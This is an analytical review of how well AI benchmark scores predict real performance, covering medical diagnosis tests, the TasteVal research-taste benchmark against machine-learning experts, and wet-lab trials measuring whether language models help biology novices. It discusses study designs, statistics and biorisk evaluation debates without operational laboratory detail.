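Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* that researchers should check medical tests for language models against real clinical data. Many such tests consist of licensing-exam questions, and people treat high scores as evidence of clinical ability without checking whether the scores predict it. In trial experiments with clinical data, Alaa and colleagues found significant gaps in the construct validity of popular medical tests, meaning how well the tests measure what they are meant to measure.

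Their complaint was mainly about exams, and Microsoft's simulated cases are much closer to what doctors do. The same question still applies to them, and the 2026 results contain a small hint of the answer:

| System | Hard cases | Emergency cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | About 80% |
| GPT-5 with MAI-DxO | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 72% | About 85% |
| GPT-5.5 with MAI-DxO | Almost 87% | About 85% |

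(Microsoft's headline scores are assumed in the table to be for GPT-5, as the four-point gain suggests.) GPT-5.5 alone is the worst of the four systems on the journal's hard cases and level with the best on the emergency cases. MAI-DxO raises GPT-5.5's score by almost 15 points on the hard cases and leaves it unchanged on the emergency cases. Four systems are too few for firm conclusions, but results on the journal's cases would have misled anyone choosing between these four for an emergency department.

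Other studies have used patient records. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (2026) compared ten physicians with an AI agent on hospital patients under identical conditions, and took the diagnosis in each patient's record as the right answer. In another study in *Science*, from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors in experiments, some of which used actual emergency department cases. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes one patient whose records led the model to suspect, correctly, that lupus was inflaming the heart.

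The diagnosis in a patient's record is whatever the treating doctors concluded, so a system that correctly disagreed with them would be marked wrong. Records also contain only the tests those doctors chose to order. Studies that follow patients forward in time avoid the limit on tests and, if they run long enough, much of the problem of mistaken diagnoses.

Microsoft has begun a study of this kind with Beth Israel. Patients will receive their normal care, including any specialist consultations, and those who agree will also talk to MAI-DxO. The researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors'. This would be the first test of MAI-DxO against something close to a hospital's full range of doctors.

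### A lead over the lone generalist

The lead over individual general physicians is far too large for the study's design to explain. Reference materials raised the physicians' scores by 14 points, grading errors account for a few points at most, and memorisation probably accounts for little. The physicians might have gained a few more points by working more slowly and carefully. On typical cases, where the comparison is fairest to generalists, MAI-DxO still leads by 33 points, and GPT-5 does about as well without MAI-DxO.

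The study provides no evidence about how specialists would score on cases in their own field. A cardiologist given the heart cases and an afternoon to think about them might score 50% or 90%. Microsoft could find out fairly cheaply by sorting the 304 cases by specialty and paying a few specialists in each to diagnose the cases in their field.

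## TasteVal: experts given preparation time and equal budgets

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave its experts much better conditions than the physicians in Microsoft's preprint, who worked quickly and mostly outside their specialties. It recruited 24 machine-learning researchers with directly relevant experience, paid each for 4 to 16 hours of reading, and then gave them the same computing budget as the models. The median researcher worked for 67 hours on a single problem. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, still outscored a baseline made from the best human attempts.

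### Choosing experiments without writing the code

Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. TasteVal fixes the problem in advance, so it covers only designing experiments and interpreting results.

In an example task from the paper, the test-taker has about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score depends equally on how well that model predicts clean text in each language. The pool has 1.5 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, so giving each language an equal share would mean repeating the Zulu text four to five times. The test-taker has to find out whether that repetition helps and how to filter out spam and navigation menus.

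The test-taker, human or model, describes one experiment at a time in words. A coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries it out and reports the result without interpreting it. The test-taker sees a score on one set of data, but the final score comes from a hidden set. TasteVal has eight tasks. Each run gets 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, within an overall limit of 120 hours. Thinking time while the chip is idle doesn't count towards the 40 hours.

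### Two ways to score a run

The first score, the performance multiplier, puts the final result on a scale between a naive solution and the best human attempt:

performance = (result − naive result) / (best human result − naive result).

If the naive solution had an error of 4.0, the best expert 3.6 and a model 3.5, the model would score 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25.

The second, the compute multiplier, measures how much computing a test-taker needs to reach a given result. A model that matches the experts with half the computing scores 2. The human baseline for this measure is the least computing that any expert on the task needed to reach each level of performance. The baseline can therefore combine one expert's fast start with another's strong finish, which makes it harder to beat than any single attempt.

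| Test-taker | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 (1.01 to 1.31) |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70) | 1.09 (0.91 to 1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 (0.94 to 1.32) |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69 to 2.33) | 1.11 (0.91 to 1.35) |
| Best human attempts | 1 | 1 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78) | 1.01 (0.80 to 1.37) |
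| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31 to 1.09) | 0.92 (0.71 to 1.15) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16 to 0.54) | 0.70 (0.39 to 0.98) |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.14) | 0.22 (0.06 to 0.48) |

Opus 5.5 is more than twice as efficient as the best experts, but its final results are only 14% further from the naive solution. Both can be true because progress slows late in a run. If the best expert needed all 40 hours to reach a result, a model 2.3 times as efficient would reach it in about 17 hours and gain relatively little in the remaining 23.

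Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole interval is above 1. The intervals are wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and a model's compute multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between them. Even so, intervals calculated by resampling so few tasks tend to be too narrow, and the usual small-sample correction would widen Opus 5.5's by nearly 30%, taking its lower limit to just under 1. However, a version of Opus 5.0 that had to think for longer between experiments scored 2.11 (1.47 to 2.96), so the evidence for a lead comes from more than one model.

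### The best attempt or the average one?

The 24 experts made one attempt each, with an average of three attempts per task and a minimum of two. The human baseline uses only the best attempt at each task, while a model's score uses all of its attempts, usually six per task, which favours the humans. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of two attempts is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of three is 0.85 above it.

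Jaffe and Sherburn show the spread of human attempts in a chart but don't list the individual scores, so the exact result against the average attempt is unknown. We can still see how much it might matter. Let a be the average human attempt's performance on the scale where the best attempt scores 1. A model's performance relative to the average attempt is then roughly its published score divided by a:

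| Model | Against the best attempt | If a = 0.9 | If a = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5.5 | 1.14 | 1.27 | 1.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.92 | 1.02 | 1.31 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

The lower value is plausible, since the paper reports large variation among the human attempts. If that value is right, models matched the average expert as early as December 2025, when GPT-5.2 came out.

The choice could matter even more for the compute multiplier. If one standard deviation among experts corresponds to a factor of two in efficiency, the best of three would be about 1.8 times as efficient as a typical expert, and Opus 5.5 about 4.1 times. Opus 5.5 would then be roughly as efficient as the best of 30 such experts, so this result does not show that it is better than everyone in the field.

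### Flaws that the design removes

TasteVal has no multiple-choice options, so test-takers can't score well by elimination. It also has no answer key, so a test-taker with a better idea than the question-writer gets full credit for it. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote new tasks and have not released them, which makes contamination unlikely but prevents outsiders from rerunning the test.

The experts worked in areas they knew, so unfamiliarity with the field explains little of the gap. Low effort, which made the human baseline for LAB-Bench's cloning questions unreliable, doesn't seem to explain it either. The best human attempts averaged 49 proposed experiments, compared with 24 for Opus 5.5. None of the 24 experts ran out of time, and all of them asked a separate AI assistant about the coding agent's progress, with a median of 28 questions per run.

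Recall is harder to rule out, because a model can remember published methods and try them one after another. Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5.0 compare 540 of the models' submissions with the literature, and it found no entirely new component in any of them. The experts' submissions had none either. About 72% of them combined published methods essentially unchanged, 20% followed an existing recipe, and 8% altered a published component. Knowing the literature is part of the task, and both the models and the experts could search the web.

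The experts and the model had equal computing budgets, but a human attempt cost $9,123 on average, including salary, while a run by Opus 5.5 cost $282. For the cost of one human attempt, Jaffe and Sherburn could have run the model about 30 times and kept the run that did best on the visible data.

### Flaws that it adds

The experts had to direct a coding agent through written descriptions, and a monitoring model rejected any that left out important details or specified the code too closely. In the best human attempts, it rejected 5.6 descriptions per run, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. The rejection rate fell by 69% between the first and last ten hours of computing, which suggests that the experts needed time to learn the format. Rejected experiments used none of the computing budget, so the rejections tried the experts' patience more than they lowered their scores. Still, some experts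 might have done better with direct access to the code. Opus 4.8 did about equally well whether or not it worked through the coding agent, but nobody tested the experts both ways.

The experts were also not allowed to ask an AI for research advice, which many researchers now do routinely. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives some idea of how much the choice of assistant can matter. People spent eight hours making a training script run faster with help from either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result the others reached in eight. The pilot compared two assistants, so it doesn't show how unaided people would have done, but researchers with a current model would probably have beaten TasteVal's experts.

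The ban is right for testing whether a model outperforms people, but it makes the result less useful to a laboratory deciding whether to keep its researchers. That decision depends on whether a researcher working with Opus 5.5 does better than Opus 5.5 alone, as mixed teams did on BrainBench.

Another concern is that every task has a clear, fast and accurate measure of progress, which real research often lacks. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which the models had to work without the scoring rule or the data for checking their progress. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with four tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The 0.54 compares a model without the scoring rule to experts who had it. If experts' efficiency also halved without it, the multiplier would return to about 1.1.

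### Slower experiments and noisier results

A biology experiment may take weeks, while a machine-learning experiment takes an hour or two. But Opus 5.5's lead on TasteVal doesn't seem to depend on running many quick experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn cut every run short, its multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 for all budgets of 10 hours or more. At the model's usual pace, 10 hours would be enough for about six experiments.

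Noise is a bigger obstacle. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. This matters little on TasteVal, where the team designed the scoring to have low noise. But if someone tests 20 changes that do nothing, the best of them will look better by almost 1.9 standard deviations of the noise, on average, by luck alone. In a field where the noise is as large as the effects, a researcher who doesn't repeat experiments will often pursue improvements that aren't real. Models could presumably learn to repeat experiments, and Opus 5.5 may already be better at this.

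It also helps to know roughly how an experiment will turn out before running it. Models predicted the scores of 1,173 TasteVal experiments from the descriptions and earlier results, and the best model's accuracy was about halfway between that of a naive guess and the limit set by random variation. The chemistry results from onepot-Bench were much less encouraging.

*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports a partly comparable test in political science. Nineteen models proposed studies of American politics, and PhD candidates and AI graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of papers by James Snyder, a leading political economist, without knowing which were which. The graders usually preferred the 2026 models' designs to Snyder's but found the models' questions substantially less valuable. Some of Snyder's papers are decades old, and standards for this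 kind of design have risen since, so the models had an advantage. Nobody carried out the proposed studies. The human graders also did not consistently agree on which questions were valuable, which weakens the finding that the models' questions were worse.

Models were also weaker than experts in other tests of judging or choosing research ideas. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models chose the better of two AI safety proposals. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% agreement among the researchers themselves. After correcting for chance, those scores are 20% and 54%. In *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026), models and panels of editors sorted management research pitches into four levels of quality. Leading models averaged 31%, barely above chance, and the panels 42%. But models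 trained on journals' publication decisions beat both, so the weakness may be fairly easy to fix. All these tests are scored by agreement with human judgement, so a model with better taste than the researchers would lose points on them.

### A narrow lead over well-prepared experts

TasteVal treats its experts more fairly than any other comparison so far. Even so, Opus 5.5 at least matches the best of about three specialists who had read up on the problem and worked on it for days, and it very probably beats a typical one by a wide margin. This result applies to machine-learning problems that someone else chose and that have a reliable score to aim for. Hall and Myers describe it more broadly, as a finding about AI's ability to "self-direct research". Testing that ability would require letting both sides choose their own problems, then waiting to see which were worth solving.

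## Trials at the laboratory bench: do test scores predict success?

Criterion evidence shows whether test scores predict success at the real task, which is physical work in the case of a laboratory test. If a model's advice is as good as its scores suggest, people who use it should get more experiments to work.

Discussions of this evidence often merge three claims: that a model answers written questions better than experts, that it helps a novice do laboratory work, and that it helps an expert do it. None of these implies the others. A model could outscore every virologist on written questions and still be useless to a novice who can't tell which parts of its answers matter. Virologists could also benefit from a model that scores lower than they do, if it catches an occasional mistake. The tests in earlier sections mostly concern the first claim, while the largest bench trial concerns the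 second.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial for which the research non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people in the summer of 2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They got safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models, but no protocols and no technical help. The scientists who assessed their samples didn't know who had used a model.

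The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The team chose them for their scores on ProtocolQA, cloning questions and the Virology Capabilities Test. One of them, o3, had outscored about 95% of virologists on the virology test. The trial therefore comes close to directly testing whether those scores predict success in the laboratory.

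Participants attempted five tasks. Three "core" tasks stood for the main stages of making a virus, though the virus here was a harmless one. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
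| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The last row shows the main outcome, which the team had registered in advance. Five people completed all three core tasks with the internet alone, and four completed them with models.

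Models showed the most promise in cell culture. People who had them succeeded about six days sooner. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of model users succeeded, compared with 62.5% of internet users. That difference was statistically significant, but the team tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests. Even if models made no difference, the chance of at least one significant result across the four tests would be nearly one in five.

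Hong and colleagues concluded that mid-2025 models did not substantially increase the number of novices who completed complex procedures but were associated with a modest benefit.

### Could the trial have missed a real benefit?

The team had expected about 19% of internet users and 40% of model users to complete the core tasks. With so few successes in either group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which here means a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. To detect a rise from p₁ to p₂ nine times out of ten, with the one-sided test the team used, each group needs roughly

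n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

For a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, that is about 350 people per group, more than four times as many as took part.

Hong and colleagues later fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32. This is above 1, even though fewer people completed those tasks with language models than without them, because the calculation also uses the other results. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the registered one.

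The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because the steps are not independent. Someone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, so a group can be ahead at every step because a few more of its members started the task.

The trial is more informative about the size of any benefit in percentage points. For the core tasks, the difference was −1.4 points, with an interval from −9.9 to +6.9. That excludes the benefit most people had predicted. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report median forecasts made before the results came out:

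| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and models | Predicted benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
| 30 superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) | 8% | 16% | 8 points |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The virologists were furthest off on how many novices would succeed, but the ratio between their two forecasts was 1.33, almost exactly what the pooled analysis estimated. They may have judged the usefulness of models fairly well but badly overestimated the novices.

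### How much of the failure was physical?

Cell culture depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, yet it was the core task on which the most people succeeded, and the evidence that models helped is strongest there. This counts against the explanation that text cannot teach someone to handle cells. However, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that novices needed to see the work done.

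Cloning went worse. Participants first had to work out which of 17 pieces of DNA to join and how, which needs no laboratory skill. By the trial's original count, 56 people in the group with models requested the right materials but only 12 made the correct products, so most of the failures appeared to have happened at the bench.

The reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, published in November 2026, changes this picture. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, of which only some were right. They went through the laboratory notebooks to see what each person had actually used in their last attempt:

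| Participants with access to models | Number |
| --- | --- |
| In the group | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right DNA in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a method that could work | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan that could not have succeeded. The other 17 failed despite having a workable plan, so lack of physical skill or time still stopped many people. Among those with a workable plan, the success rate was 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the original count.

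If better advice had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who spotted the right DNA are likely to be more careful at the bench too. These figures cover only the group with models, so they don't show how often internet users made the same mistakes. Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates.

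Cloning probably also decided the main outcome. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try to produce the virus, so anyone who completed both virus production and cloning had completed all the core tasks. Fourteen people with models produced the virus, compared with nine who had only the internet, but only four of the 14 also completed the cloning, compared with five of the nine. These numbers are very small, but they are consistent with models having helped with cell culture and virus production and given poor help with cloning.

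The team had chosen these models partly for their scores on cloning questions, so the failure raises doubts about whether such scores predict success at the bench. LAB-Bench's cloning questions are multiple choice, but a novice facing 17 pieces of DNA isn't given a short list of answers that includes the right one.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written prompts much better. They think a new trial could find a larger benefit. The forecasters were more cautious after learning the 2025 result. Their median prediction was that 7% of people with models would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030.

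### A good answer needs a good question

The Virology Capabilities Test gives a model an expert's description of the problem, in technical language, with the relevant details. A novice may not know which details are relevant. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices also struggle to recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question. In their trial, 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image. Between the second week and the eighth, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those using the internet became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

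People who used models more heavily did not clearly do better at cell culture. The estimated effect was positive but very uncertain, and people may have used the models more because they were stuck. We therefore can't conclude much about whether people who were better at using the models would have benefited more from them.

Novices do much better on computer-based tests when they can use AI models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised their accuracy on a set of biology tests from about 5% to over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% with only the internet. Their score with models was higher than the virologists' average of 22.1% but well below the 43.8% that o3 scored by itself. The studies differ in other ways, but novices seem to lose much of a model's ability when they use it, even on tests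 that involve no laboratory work.

Models raised novices' scores on the virology test more than fivefold, but their success on a typical laboratory task only perhaps 1.4-fold. Part of the difference comes from how the test was built. Its writers looked for questions that nobody could answer by searching the internet, which lowers the scores of a group that has only the internet. Basic laboratory technique, by contrast, is covered in many online videos. A model can therefore help far more than a search engine on the hardest questions and still add little on the ones a beginner faces.

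### When trained scientists carry out a model's ideas

In December 2025, a company experiment tested a model's suggestions with scientists rather than beginners. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes work with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, on a routine cloning method. GPT-5 proposed changes, scientists tried them and reported the results, and GPT-5 used those results to propose more changes. The scientists answered clarifying questions but contributed no ideas.

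The best combination produced 79 times as many verified clones as the standard protocol from the same amount of DNA. Most of the improvement came from a simple change in how the bacteria were handled, which gave a 36-fold gain. A new way of joining the DNA, which added two proteins to the reaction, gave a 2.6-fold gain. The two gains roughly multiply, since 2.6 × 36 is about 94 and their sum is only about 39, though OpenAI calls the combined effect additive.

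The team screened 44 versions of the first step and 13 of the second, measuring each only once. Picking the best of many single measurements favours lucky results, and several of the top candidates showed smaller effects when the team retested them. The final figures come from three independent repeats, which removes much of this bias. The team also tested each of the two added proteins alone, and each made the reaction worse than the standard method. This is good evidence that the gain came from the combination and not from an incidental change in conditions.

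This is criterion evidence, because a model's suggestion worked at the bench. But the experiment compared the suggestion with a standard protocol, whereas the written tests compare models with people. Nobody gave molecular biologists the same 57 trials. They might well have found the 36-fold gain, because other researchers had already published a similar approach. OpenAI also says the improvements are specific to its set-up, and doesn't expect the new way of joining DNA to replace the standard one for most purposes.

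A later part of the project offers limited evidence about physical skill. A robot ran the standard protocol and one of GPT-5's early improvements. The improvement helped about as much as it had when people did the work (2.1-fold compared with 2.4-fold), but the robot got only about a tenth as many colonies as people did with either protocol. This suggests that a better protocol can help even when it is carried out poorly, though it may still produce too few colonies to use.

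In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and had it look for cheaper ways to make proteins outside living cells. GPT-5 cut the cost per gram by 40% compared with the state of the art. The state of the art is a tougher baseline than a standard protocol because it reflects what specialists achieved when they were trying to do well. The comparison is still not on equal terms, because those specialists did not necessarily have an automated laboratory. Companies are also more likely to publish such projects when they succeed.

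### Is written evidence good enough?

Critics such as Peppin and colleagues, in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), want studies closer to real conditions. They are concerned with whether AI makes biological attacks easier, but the same objection applies to claims about scientific ability, because a written test may not measure what limits people in practice.

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* accepts much of this but still defends written tests. It ranks evidence in four tiers, from lowest to highest: theoretical arguments, tests of models on a computer, trials of whether people do better real work with AI, and actual incidents. Tests are cheap enough to run on every new model, while a trial takes so long that its models are out of date before the results appear. SecureBio compares tests to laboratory studies of a drug, which are worth doing even though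 they can't replace a clinical trial. SecureBio makes such tests, so it has an interest in defending them, but it is frank about their flaws and says the link between test scores and real harm is poorly understood.

It also argues that a low score can rule out a danger, because a model that clearly lacks the knowledge for a task is unlikely to help anyone do it. That was a good argument when models trailed experts. METR (2026), in a post by a member of the trial team, points out that models now outperform experts on most of these tests, so the tests can no longer provide that reassurance. The post calls for trials about twice a year to check what the scores mean.

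Cost may be less of an obstacle to trials than it seems. METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Rerunning a test on a new model is far cheaper than rerunning a trial, but tests also stop being useful, often within months. Staff time was scarcer than money, since setting up the trial took a team of four more than a year.

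Researchers also disagree about whether hands-on skill is much of a barrier at all. Epoch AI, in its 2025 review of AI companies' biology tests, doubted that it is the main obstacle. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing from long laboratory experience that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on other people's inexperience. The trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the internet users taught themselves cell culture in eight weeks, and most of the people who failed at cloning had a faulty plan, but more than half of those with a workable plan still failed.

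Tests can also more closely resemble laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 tasks in which a model has to interpret raw data from routine experiments. Such data include ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which tests built from published figures can miss. The tasks don't cover the lab work needed to produce the data.

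SecureBio's best proposal is to look for "correlates of uplift", test results that predict how much a model helps people in a trial. Finding one requires several models with different scores and a separate measure of how much each model helped. The Active Site trial can't provide this by itself because participants could switch freely between three companies' models, so there is only one result for all of them together. A trial that gave each group a single model, for instance one old and one new, would begin to show whether a model that scores 10 points higher on a written test helps people more at the bench. METR says that adding another model to a trial is straightforward once the participants are in place, though each extra group would need enough participants of its own.

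### The experts missing from the trials

The Active Site trial had no expert participants and gave the novices no expert help, so it doesn't change the gap between models and experts on written tests, where o3 outscored most virologists in their own specialties. But the trial, which tested what beginners could do with o3's help, undermines using that score to predict results in the laboratory. The forecasters had also made such predictions and were mostly wrong.

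It also does not show how much a model helps someone who already knows how to clone DNA. A trained biologist would ask better questions and notice more bad advice, but would have less to gain on routine tasks. METR expects trials with experts to be harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define.

Researchers could also make the written tests' comparison at the bench by adding a third group of novices who can message a human specialist but have no access to a model. If those novices did much better than the ones with a model, the written tests would be failing to measure something important about expertise. If they did equally badly, the low success rates would reflect beginners' limitations more than the quality of the advice.
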